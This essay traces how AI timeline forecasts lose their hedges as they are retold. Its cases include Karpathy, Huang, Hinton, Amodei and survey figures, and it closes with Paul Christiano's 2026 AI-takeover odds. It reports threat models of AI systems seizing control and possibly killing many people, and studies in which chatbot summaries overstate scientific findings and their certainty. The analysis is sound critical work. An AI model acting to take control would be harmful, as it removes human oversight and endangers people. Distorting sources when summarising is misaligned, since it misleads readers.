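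| Version | Milestone | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's answer | Agents one could hire like an intern | About a decade |
| Episode title | AGI | A decade |
| Coacci | Agents that "even work" | A decade |
| Çıtak | Functional agents | At least a decade |
| Roytburg | AGI | At least a decade |

Adding "at least" matters most to anyone making plans, though it looks like the smallest change in the table. A guess that "feels like a decade" is a central estimate. If Karpathy meant it roughly as a median, he thought the milestone about as likely to arrive before late 2035 as after it. "At least a decade" rules out any date before then. A government that took Karpathy's view seriously would want to be ready for AGI in, say, 2031, but it would see no need if it relied on Fortune's wording.

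Applying the ten-year estimate to AGI instead of agents makes Karpathy sound more optimistic about AI, while adding "at least" makes him sound less optimistic. Most people took the interview as pessimistic. One chief executive wrote on X that if it did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would, and Fortune asked in a headline whether it had just done so.

In his response, Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than other people's, but still considered ten years bullish by most standards. Roytburg took the comparison to be with "many public predictions". According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, it was with people at San Francisco house parties and on Karpathy's own Twitter feed. The difference matters because dividing ten years by five or ten gives AGI in one or two years, a common enough view at certain parties in 2025 but not among forecasters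 in general. The essay put expectations in its author's own circle at four to ten years.

Fortune also used the quotation "the models are not there" in its headline, and the article followed it with Karpathy's remark that the industry was pretending its work was amazing when "it's slop". Karpathy said both in answer to a question about coding, after describing how AI tools had misunderstood an unusual program he was writing. A few sentences later he called the models amazing. The article included that remark ten paragraphs further down, in a discussion of agents.

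More accurate titles were possible. The Decoder's headline, *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away*, kept agents as the milestone and gave no number. Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discussed the interview under a duller title that is very nearly what Karpathy said, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*.

### Huang's "now"

The host's title for the Karpathy interview emphasized AGI. When Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, the host's title was about Nvidia and "the AI Revolution" and did not mention AGI, but other people made AGI the main story.

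Nearly two hours into the interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman agrees with Huang that any AGI date depends on the definition. He then offers one that he calls perhaps "ridiculous": an AI that can essentially do Huang's job, by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asks whether that is five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Huang answers, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

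Fridman asks whether an AI could run such a company. Huang says it's "possible", and points out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but hadn't said "forever". He suggests that an AI might build a small app that a few billion people pay 50 cents to use, and that the business might fold soon afterwards. Two billion customers would bring in a billion dollars. But a company's revenue isn't its value, and a company about to close might be worth very little, so the example hardly meets even Fridman's definition. Huang had also moved from saying that AI had done something to saying that it might.

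Less than two minutes after announcing AGI, Huang says that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia are "zero percent". He thus gives different answers to the two parts of Fridman's definition. An AI might produce a company briefly worth a billion dollars, but it could not do Huang's job, if that means building Nvidia.

The famous sentences last about four seconds. A clip would have to run about three minutes to include both Fridman's definition and the "zero percent". Even someone who watched the episode's whole "AGI timeline" chapter would miss the "zero percent", because it comes just after the start of the next chapter, "Future of programming".

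Any quotation leaves out some context, but in *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), the communication researcher Matthew McGlone argued that the fault lies in leaving out nearby words that make the speaker's meaning clear. Without Fridman's definition, for example, nobody can tell what Huang was claiming to have achieved. The "zero percent" is nearly as important, but a clip could safely omit the story about radiologists that Huang told next.

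The press coverage kept different parts of the interview. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* quoted the AGI claim in the headline and gave Fridman's definition, correctly attributed, in the second paragraph. Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* kept the "zero percent" but replaced the definition with a general one, AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. That made Huang seem to contradict himself, and the article concluded that he had "walked back" his claim. He did qualify it, but much of the apparent retreat came from judging his answer by a definition that nobody in the interview had used. The article also found a "shift" from Huang's 2023 forecast that AGI was about five years away, although in that forecast AGI meant outperforming people on intelligence tests.

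Some readers put the context back. On the forum Tildes, the user moocow1452 shared the excerpt under the title *Nvidia CEO declares AI could start, grow, and run a successful technology company*, which replaces the word "AGI" with what Fridman had meant by it. The post's web address still contains the words "achieved AGI", which suggests someone changed the title after posting. moocow1452 noted that Fridman had set the terms and that Huang had immediately weakened his own claim, but thought it still mattered somewhat that Nvidia's chief executive had said the words.

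On 6 September 2026, Huang posted on X that OpenAI's new Astra model had achieved AGI, this time with no interviewer to supply a definition. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counted two earlier declarations and noted that the post did not mention the billion-dollar company. So although the short clip from March misrepresented Huang's answer to Fridman, it may have given a fair idea of how freely he uses the term. The post also gave the number of Nvidia chips used to train the model, and the critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

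Nobody could check the claim without a definition, so Roytburg went back to the one from March. A technology analyst replied that the question was "a hypothetical" until an AI had built a billion-dollar business. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, used a stricter standard, an AI as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and said that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". The article also reported that Huang had "defined the word himself" in March, but the definition was Fridman's. The difference matters because if the definition had been Huang's own, he could have been held to it in September.

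### Whether reading on corrects the impression

What a headline leaves out matters less if people who read the article still get the right idea. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested whether they do in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014). They gave people accurate articles and changed only the headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen very slightly over the past year but fallen substantially over the past decade. Some readers saw a headline about the rise and others saw one about the fall. Both headlines were true, but the one about the rise emphasized a minor detail.

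When factual articles like this one had a misleading headline, readers remembered the details that fitted the headline better than those that didn't. Their conclusions were still fairly sound, apparently because the mismatch was obvious enough that they noticed it and allowed for it.

Headlines misled readers more in opinion articles. In one article, an expert's view that genetically modified food was safe appeared alongside a layperson's worries. People who had read a headline about the worries went on to predict more harm from such food than the article supported. Ecker and colleagues suggested that a headline steers people towards one interpretation as they read, and that people then find it hard to revise a first impression in memory.

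An interview about AI timelines is more like the opinion articles, because listeners have to weigh a person's judgement and can't look up the right answer. Someone who has just clicked on "AGI is still a decade away" will probably hear Karpathy's remarks about agents as remarks about AGI. However, the experiment did not test podcasts, and a two-hour conversation gives listeners many more chances to change their minds than a short article does. Its participants also read the articles, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may see only the headline. Reading or listening further probably helps, but it may not undo the effect of a misleading title.

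A second experiment paired articles with a photograph of someone in the story. The headline affected people's impression of the face, even when the headline was about someone else. Podcast thumbnails put the guest's face next to a few words in large type, and the guest may not have chosen or even said any of them.

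## What is lost when a forecast is retold

Many people who hear about a forecast never even see the headline. They might hear it from a colleague who read an article by someone who had watched a clip. Each person works from the previous version, so once someone drops a hedge, it stays out unless a later person goes back to the original.

### A message passed along ten people

Psychologists study these chains with a formal version of the game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) sent information about triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent, along 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes at a computer reading six media articles with differing views on triclosan's safety. The researchers then shut down the computer and brought in a second person,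 and the two talked for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on.

The researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information in transcripts of the conversations. In the chain they describe most fully, the first conversation contained 30 of them. Thirteen reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the last conversation.

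Across all 15 chains, losses were heaviest in the first couple of conversations. After that, each remaining piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every step. Personal anecdotes and medical side effects disappeared at about the same rate, and there was no statistically significant difference between any of the categories.

If hedges behave like other information, they can vanish without anyone wanting to remove them. Suppose each of the four parts of a forecast (the milestone, the spread of dates, the conditions and the source of the numbers) has an 80% chance of surviving a retelling, independently of the others. The chance that all four survive is

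0.8⁴ ≈ 41% after one retelling, and 0.8¹² ≈ 7% after three

The experiment is only an illustration, since nobody in it passed on a forecast. But a forecast is unusually easy to distort, because losing any one of its parts can change its meaning.

The chains also diverged. One came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage. When the researchers compared pairs of chains, on average 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from the other's. By the tenth conversation, the average had risen to 87%.

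The message became more worrying mainly because people forgot the good news sooner. The researchers classed each sentence as reassuring, alarming or neutral. Both reassuring and alarming sentences became rarer, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster, so the proportion of alarming sentences grew. According to the curves the researchers fitted, the tenth conversation had about 11% as many reassuring sentences as the first, and 24% as many alarming ones.

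### What the teller already believes

People also shifted the message towards their own views. Those who were more worried about triclosan at the end of the experiment had tended to drop reassuring statements and keep or add alarming ones, while less worried people tended to do the opposite. The correlation was weak, at 0.25. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated that listeners, in turn, moved a little under halfway from their earlier view towards the tone of the message they heard.

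That estimate is probably too high. Almost nobody had heard of triclosan beforehand, so the researchers used people's worry about chemicals in food and cosmetics as a stand-in for their starting view. They then compared how far each person moved from that starting score with how far the message was from it. Any error in the starting score shifts both distances in the same direction, which makes listeners look more easily influenced than they were.

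The researchers also simulated longer chains of like-minded people. When everyone started out very worried, a balanced message grew more alarming until it matched what they already thought and no longer changed anyone's mind. Among neutral people, a balanced message could drift to either extreme by chance. If AI forecasts behave similarly, "an even chance by 2029" might become "by 2029" among people who expect AI soon and "they admit it's a coin toss" among sceptics.

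Online, though, people can link to the original or paste its exact words, which the participants could not do, so written retellings should lose less than spoken ones, at least when the reteller opens the link.

### The first retelling is often the source's own

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) looked for the source of exaggeration in science news, for which people tend to blame journalists. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, each with the original paper and any news stories about it (668 in all). They rated claims about causes on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks below "can increase", which ranks below "increases".

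About a third or more of the press releases already went further than the paper, and news stories usually followed them:

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim about a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

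The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may both be prone to exaggerate the same findings. But 10–18% of stories were exaggerated even when the press release was not.

Exaggeration did not clearly bring more coverage. In all three comparisons, exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to produce at least one news story. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a real advantage of 20 points or more. Among releases that made claims about causes, 69% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, although few releases had caveats. Forecasters therefore have some reason to worry less that hedges will put reporters off.

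Press offices may have responded to the first study. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of a sample of releases from 2014 overstated a causal claim, compared with 13% of a sample from 2015, after the first study was published. The samples were small, so the drop might be due to chance, and the accompanying drop in news exaggeration was not statistically significant.

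### When a chatbot does the retelling

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. It looked for summaries that stretched a finding by applying a result from particular patients to a whole category of people, changing the past tense to the present, or turning the result into a recommendation. One abstract reported that specified weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 left out the doses and the 26 weeks and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

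Asking for accuracy often made things worse. These are the shares of texts with at least one broad conclusion of this kind, for 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They also compared three of the systems with doctors who summarise research for other doctors, and the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The doctors are a demanding standard, and most science journalists would probably also do worse.

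The finding itself became broader when it was retold. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The paper had measured whether the models' conclusions were broader than those in the original texts, not whether they were wrong, and the 73% came from one model under one prompt.

A summary can broaden a claim and still hedge it, as in "dulaglutide may help young people". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, therefore looked at certainty separately, using more recent models. They asked models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers as if for The New York Times, then had another model judge which version sounded more certain. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases, raising it more often than lowering it. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed it in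 about 70%, mostly raising it, while GPT-5.4 changed it in 46%, mostly lowering it.

For comparison, the same judging model detected a change in 24% of news sentences that people had written about the same findings. But certainty is hard to judge. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare pairs of sentences, the participants agreed with each other only weakly, though the model matched their average opinion better than a typical participant did.

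The researchers also had models rewrite their own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. With sentences from radiology reports, the change kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, so there may have been more hedges to lose. A carefully written timeline forecast also contains many hedges, so it may keep changing with each retelling, as the radiology sentences did.

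An instruction to preserve certainty, added to two others about meaning and unsupported content, reduced changes in certainty in the news task from 64% to 42% on average. It also made the remaining errors roughly as likely to understate certainty as to overstate it. This mainly helps someone who reads many summaries, since any single summary may still misstate the certainty.

Experiments with lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, have given conflicting results. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the lowest setting. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested chains of translations, also found that controlling temperature limited the distortion. But Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at the lowest setting. The experiments measured different things, and a less random model may keep the facts while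 replacing an unusual hedge with a more familiar, confident phrase.

Some original forecasts may also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "possibly" had become 22.8% rarer in abstracts of machine-learning papers since language models came into wide use. AI-assisted writing could explain the decline, but so could a change in what researchers publish.

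### Machine-made podcasts

Tests of how well AI summarises podcasts are hard to find. The closest research tests the reverse task, making podcasts from documents. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) had several models convert about 1,500 documents into conversations between a host and an expert. GPT-4o then scored each turn from 1 to 5 for how well the document supported it. The highest average was 3.89, which GPT-4o gave to its own conversations. All the models are now old.

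Their example of an error is more worrying for forecasts than the scores are. Google's NotebookLM made a podcast from a 2017 paper and mentioned ChatGPT, which did not exist until 2022, as part of the paper's legacy. The statement was true, but it was not in the paper. A podcast made from an old AI forecast could also mix in later events, and listeners would credit the forecaster with foresight or blame them for a mistake they did not make.

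Retelling a conversation adds the risk of misreporting who said what. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a catalogue of errors in AI summaries of dialogue, lists swapping the speakers and attributing to someone a remark that nobody made. People also confuse speakers, as when a reporter credited Jensen Huang with Lex Fridman's definition of AGI. Newspapers' own AI products can make such errors too. Semafor's *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reported that some of the Post's product team regarded the errors as a normal part of introducing a new feature.

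### Minsky's "three to eight years"

Life magazine sent Brad Darrach to write about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. His article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Critics of AI forecasts still quote the prediction.

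Retellings of Minsky's 1970 prediction usually leave out the next paragraph of Darrach's article. Darrach checked the prediction with other AI researchers, and many thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful". A common reply was "give us 15 years". The article therefore doesn't support treating Minsky's dates as the whole field's view in 1970. Darrach reported that all of the researchers expected such a machine eventually, but the common 15-year estimate, which meant 1985, was not much more accurate than Minsky's.

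According to later accounts, Minsky disputed the quotation. A recording or Darrach's notes might show whether it is accurate, but the article alone can't. The article contains careless mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", though Minsky also had a reputation for saying outrageous things. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that before a 1993 interview, a former associate of Minsky's advised him to ask Minsky whether he meant what he said, and to use only what Minsky had said three times. Darrach may have misquoted Minsky, or quoted a provocation accurately and mistaken it for a forecast.

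The story has kept changing. AIWS, a website with a series on the history of AI, repeats the prediction but calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Shakey had wheels and a box-shaped body, and Darrach compared it to an ice-cream van.

### Hinton's missing ten years

At a 2016 conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

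Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, cuts off the quotation just before Hinton mentions ten years and gives 2021 as the predicted date. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* also keeps only the five years, and broadens the prediction to AI doing "all of the things radiologists can do". That is a much harder milestone, because radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton was partly responsible for the confusion, and later told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only analyzing images.

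In a June 2026 podcast, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton himself recalled predicting that "in about 5 years radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore". His retelling leaves out the hedge that it might take ten years, and changes the claim from AI doing better than radiologists to AI taking over part of their work.

The missing words doubled the time Hinton allowed, but that time has now run out as well, and he admits he was wrong about the timing. He had hedged only the date, not the outcome. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that Hinton spoke with "extraordinary confidence" and that none of the other AI researchers on stage objected.

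The usual evidence against him is that the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016. This is strong evidence against his advice to stop training them, but weaker evidence about whether AI reads scans better than they do, because hospitals can have many reasons to keep hiring radiologists.

### Amodei's 90% of code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He then said that in 12 months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", where both "may" and "essentially" are hedges.

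Entrepreneur reported that AI *will* write "every line of code within the next year", and printed Amodei's own sentence in the next paragraph. A single line written by a person would disprove the magazine's version but would not disprove what Amodei said. Fortune (2025) wrote of "90% of all the code produced" and began by warning that the prediction could mean the loss of thousands of jobs. It also reported that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

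Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the forecast, charitably interprets it as being about Anthropic's own code. By then, several articles had reported that AI was writing 90% of that code. The post describes these reports as a fair summary of what Amodei had told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, but expresses doubt that the 90% claim was true.

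In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). So at Anthropic, the part of Amodei's forecast that he hedged seems to have come true about two months early, and the part he stated more firmly a little late. Cherny was promoting his own product, but his claim was about the present, so his colleagues could easily have contradicted it.

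If the forecast meant that AI would write 90% of all code anywhere by September 2025, it almost certainly failed, because banks and government departments do not change how they write software in six months. The original wording could mean either this or a forecast about Anthropic alone. Someone who knows only Fortune's version will therefore think Amodei was badly wrong, while someone who applies the forecast to Anthropic will think he was nearly right.

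### "Half of AI researchers"

Survey results lose their conditions in a similar way. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* collects two versions of a claim that spread widely in 2023. Tristan Harris, a campaigner on technology and society, wrote on his website that half of AI researchers "believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction from an inability to control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in TIME that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, without mentioning control.

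Both versions come from the AI Impacts survey that *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) introduced. About 17% of the researchers contacted replied, and only some of them received the question behind the claim. Those who answered it estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction *or* a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%, so half of them gave at least that figure. Harris and Tegmark both attributed the answers to "AI researchers" rather than to these respondents, and left out the outcome in which humanity survives without power.

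Another version of the question did not mention control, and its median was 5%. That is odd, because this version also covers disasters AI could cause in other ways, such as when people deliberately use it as a weapon, so the probability can't be lower. Mentioning loss of control may have made disaster easier to imagine, or the groups answering the two questions may have differed by chance. A campaigner could quote the 10% and a sceptic the 5% from the same survey.

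Critics also produced a misleading number. Upcarta's article gives a response rate of 4% for the question, which sounds as if 96% of researchers refused to answer it. Most of them never replied to the survey, and only about a quarter of those who did answered this version of the question. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the four versions gave similar results. In 2023 the median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on one small group, though it does not show what the researchers who ignored the survey think.

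The larger 2023 survey also suggests that "half" was roughly right. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. An accurate version of the 2022 claim would be that half of the researchers who answered one question gave at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI and then die out or permanently lose power.

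## One forecast traced from lecture to headline

Minsky's forecast lost its context over half a century, while Paul Christiano's was retold about a dozen times in a month. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend, and he helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, then went on the Dwarkesh Podcast and CNN. He gave odds for two events that reporters could easily confuse, an AI takeover and the arrival of AI capable of one.

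### What Christiano said in Toronto

The lectures took place on the evenings of 9 to 11 November, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) printed long extracts from the first. Christiano began with what he called the most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He immediately defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

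Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. He said that even if they survived, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty". By his definition, then, a takeover is a loss of control, which may lead to mass death.

He put no single number on "high risk". He thought the chance of a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. He did not expect companies to go quite that fast, but said that even with realistic policy responses the risk "remains exceptionally high". He also saw "meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months, though he thought much of the three-year risk would come later.

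The opening sentence therefore omits the coin-flip forecast's condition, which could make a large difference. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026), a Gizmodo report, gives Christiano's overall estimates from September, which he called subjective judgements. He gave a 4% chance that humans would catastrophically lose control of AI in the next year, and a 15% chance that this would happen in the next three years. He may well have grown more worried by November, since he told the Toronto audience that recent months had been "extremely alarming". But some of the gap between 15% and a coin flip must come from the assumption of full speed.

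### "The most likely reason they will die"

Christiano also told the audience, without giving a deadline, that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". The most likely cause of death can still be fairly unlikely, just as a modal year can be, but the sentence is easy to hear as a prediction that most of them will die that way. A person might have a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident, 25% of dying from cancer, 20% from heart disease and 25% from everything else combined. AI is then the most likely cause, yet there is a 70% chance that something else will kill them.

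Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quoted the full sentence for Newsweek, but the headline changed "most people in this room" to "you". That is a modest stretch, because the lectures were for the general public and the audience had no special exposure to AI. The page's description, which search engines can display, is milder than the lecture. It says an AI accident "could be" the most likely cause of death for "many people". The article's only version of the three-year forecast is also milder, because it says AI might *try* to take over, and an attempt might fail.

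Dellinger wrote that AI could "soon" become a deadlier threat than heart disease or cancer. Christiano did expect some of the danger soon, but his statement about causes of death applied to the rest of people's lives.

### Someone else's 20%

The Gizmodo report kept both the deadline and the condition on the coin-flip forecast. It then quoted two other researchers. One, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would prevent people from going about life normally. They might be "dead or enslaved", or suffer collateral damage from a major war or the release of bioweapons.

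Four days later, Wilkins (2026), in the Futurism article *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, attributed Shlegeris's words to Christiano. The article cites Gizmodo and joins the quotation to a genuine remark of Christiano's with "Christiano continued". The headline adds "in One Year". It overstates even Shlegeris's view, because his 20% also covered people who were alive and free but caught up in a war.

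Wilkins opened by suggesting that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had given those odds for a three-year period, if AI was built in the fastest and least careful way, which makes them close to his worst case. The same article has the fullest quotation of his condition, including "in the easiest way we can", so a reader who got that far could have corrected the first sentence.

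The error appeared in Ukrainian the next day. 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) credits Futurism and repeats the 20% as Christiano's, under a headline meaning roughly that we may be enslaved or dead within a year. It softens Wilkins's claim that within months AI accidents "will" be people's most likely cause of death, changing "will" to "may", but Christiano had not attached any number of months to that claim. Checking the 20% would have been quick, because Gizmodo's three-minute article names Shlegeris immediately before the quotation.

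### Which versions kept the condition

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia, quoted the "high risk" sentence and the warning about the next six to 12 months, and left out the coin flip. The quotation is faithful, because Christiano had stated the high risk without a condition, but without the coin flip readers get no idea what "high" means.

EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) did more than any other report to preserve the forecast's condition. The full headline continues "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps", and the article explains that the figure is conditional. But it changed the condition. A company could neglect safety and still build more slowly than it could, so EconoTimes' wording applies the near-50% odds to more possible futures than Christiano's did.

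The starkest line belongs to Wells, whose subtitle has a top AI researcher saying on Tuesday that "AI will probably kill most of us". Whether that is fair depends on Tuesday's lecture, the second of the three. Monday's statements would not support it as a three-year forecast. Suppose development goes at full speed, and suppose a takeover would have a 70% chance of killing most people, which is a generous reading of "reasonably likely many people would die". The chance of most people dying in a takeover within three years would then be

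0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35

or 35%, and lower still if development were slower. The subtitle has no deadline, though, and Christiano had said something close to it in September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider, quotes his statement on joining the board. If people built superintelligence without stronger methods of alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and in that case most people 可能 die. The Chinese word can mean either "may" or "probably", so the translation leaves the strength of the claim uncertain. If he meant "probably", Wells's subtitle matches what Christiano thought would follow from building superintelligence that way. It still turns a warning about one course of action into a forecast of what will happen.

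| Version | Probability | Period | Event | Condition | Speaker's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture, opening | "High risk" | Three years | AI takeover | None | Guest lecturer |
| Field | "High risk" | Three years | AI takeover | None | Former OpenAI researcher |
| Lecture, on the odds | "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | AI takeover | Fastest, easiest development | Guest lecturer |
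| Dellinger | Coin flip | Three years | AI takeover | Labs build as quickly as they can | OpenAI Foundation board member |
| EconoTimes, headline | Near 50% | Three years | AI takeover | Labs fail to take proactive steps | OpenAI Foundation board member |
| Wilkins, opening | Coin toss at best | "The next year or so" | "World-ending" takeover | None | OpenAI Foundation board member |
| Lecture, on deaths | Most likely cause | None | Death in an AI accident, for most people in the room | None | Guest lecturer |
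| Gibbs, headline | Most likely cause | None | "You" die in an AI accident | None | OpenAI board member |
| Wells, subtitle | "Probably" | None | AI kills most of us | None | "Top AI researcher" |

The coverage most often kept the word "takeover" and the three-year deadline. It most often left out the definition of a takeover, even though Christiano had given it at the start. Wells printed the definition, and EconoTimes gave a partial version, in which people can no longer stop a powerful system after a failure. Writers who left it out tended to describe something worse than Christiano had. Dellinger joked about "total annihilation of humanity", and Wilkins called the takeover "world-ending", while Christiano had allowed for a takeover that people survive.

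### "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk"

On the podcast, released on 16 November, Patel asked Christiano how likely a takeover was in the next six to 12 months. Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that would significantly slow them down. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the current trajectory continued and developers did not slow down.

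The first answer is rough. It is clearly higher than 1%, but whether it is much higher than September's 4% is less clear. By subtraction, 4% is nearer to 1% than to 10%, but by ratio it is nearer to 10%, since 4 is four times 1 and 10 is only two and a half times 4. Christiano used 10% as a baseline in the next sentence, so Constantin (2026) had good reason for the "about 10%" in The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The article quotes Christiano's exact words and keeps both the higher risk at full speed and the condition on the one-third chance of superintelligence. EconoTimes dropped the "about" and reported "a 10% chance".

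A reader who saw "about 10%" in one headline and "near 50%" in another might think that Christiano had changed his mind within a week. But the first covers one year and allows for some caution, while the second covers three years at full speed. A steady risk of 21% a year comes to roughly 50% over three years:

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51

and 21% is certainly "significantly more" than 10%. Christiano thought much of the risk was further out, so his full-speed figure for the first year might be somewhat lower than that. EconoTimes warned readers that the two estimates covered different periods, which few other reports had any need to do because they gave only one of them.

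Patel titled the episode "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". The title is about AI that is *able* to overthrow a government, so it corresponds to the one-third chance of superintelligence, not the 10% chance of a takeover. Someone skimming a list of episodes could easily miss the "can". The title also leaves out the odds and the condition, which Patel's summary includes.

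Christiano used almost the same words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it was urgent to find out whether AI that "could overthrow the government" was three, six or 12 months away. Patel chose the longest of these periods, and his title, though alarming, is fair.

Mowshowitz, the blogger who also analysed Karpathy's interview, summarises the forecast more loosely. His summary gives a 50% chance that things "end disastrously" if people press ahead as fast as they can. This keeps the condition but omits the three years and replaces takeover with a vaguer outcome. However, he prints long passages of the podcast transcript below his paraphrases and links to recordings of all three lectures, so readers can easily check his account.

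### Board member or private citizen

Patel's summary notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. The Next Web's headline calls him an "OpenAI board member", though the line below it says he was not speaking as one. The label is true but loose. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano sits on the nonprofit's board and on its safety and security committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

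There is a good case for using the label, since people may reasonably want to know that someone who oversees safety at OpenAI puts the risk of a takeover at around 10%. But a headline with a job title and a percentage can look like the organisation's own estimate or a leak of inside information. Some of the evidence Christiano cited was public, such as the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

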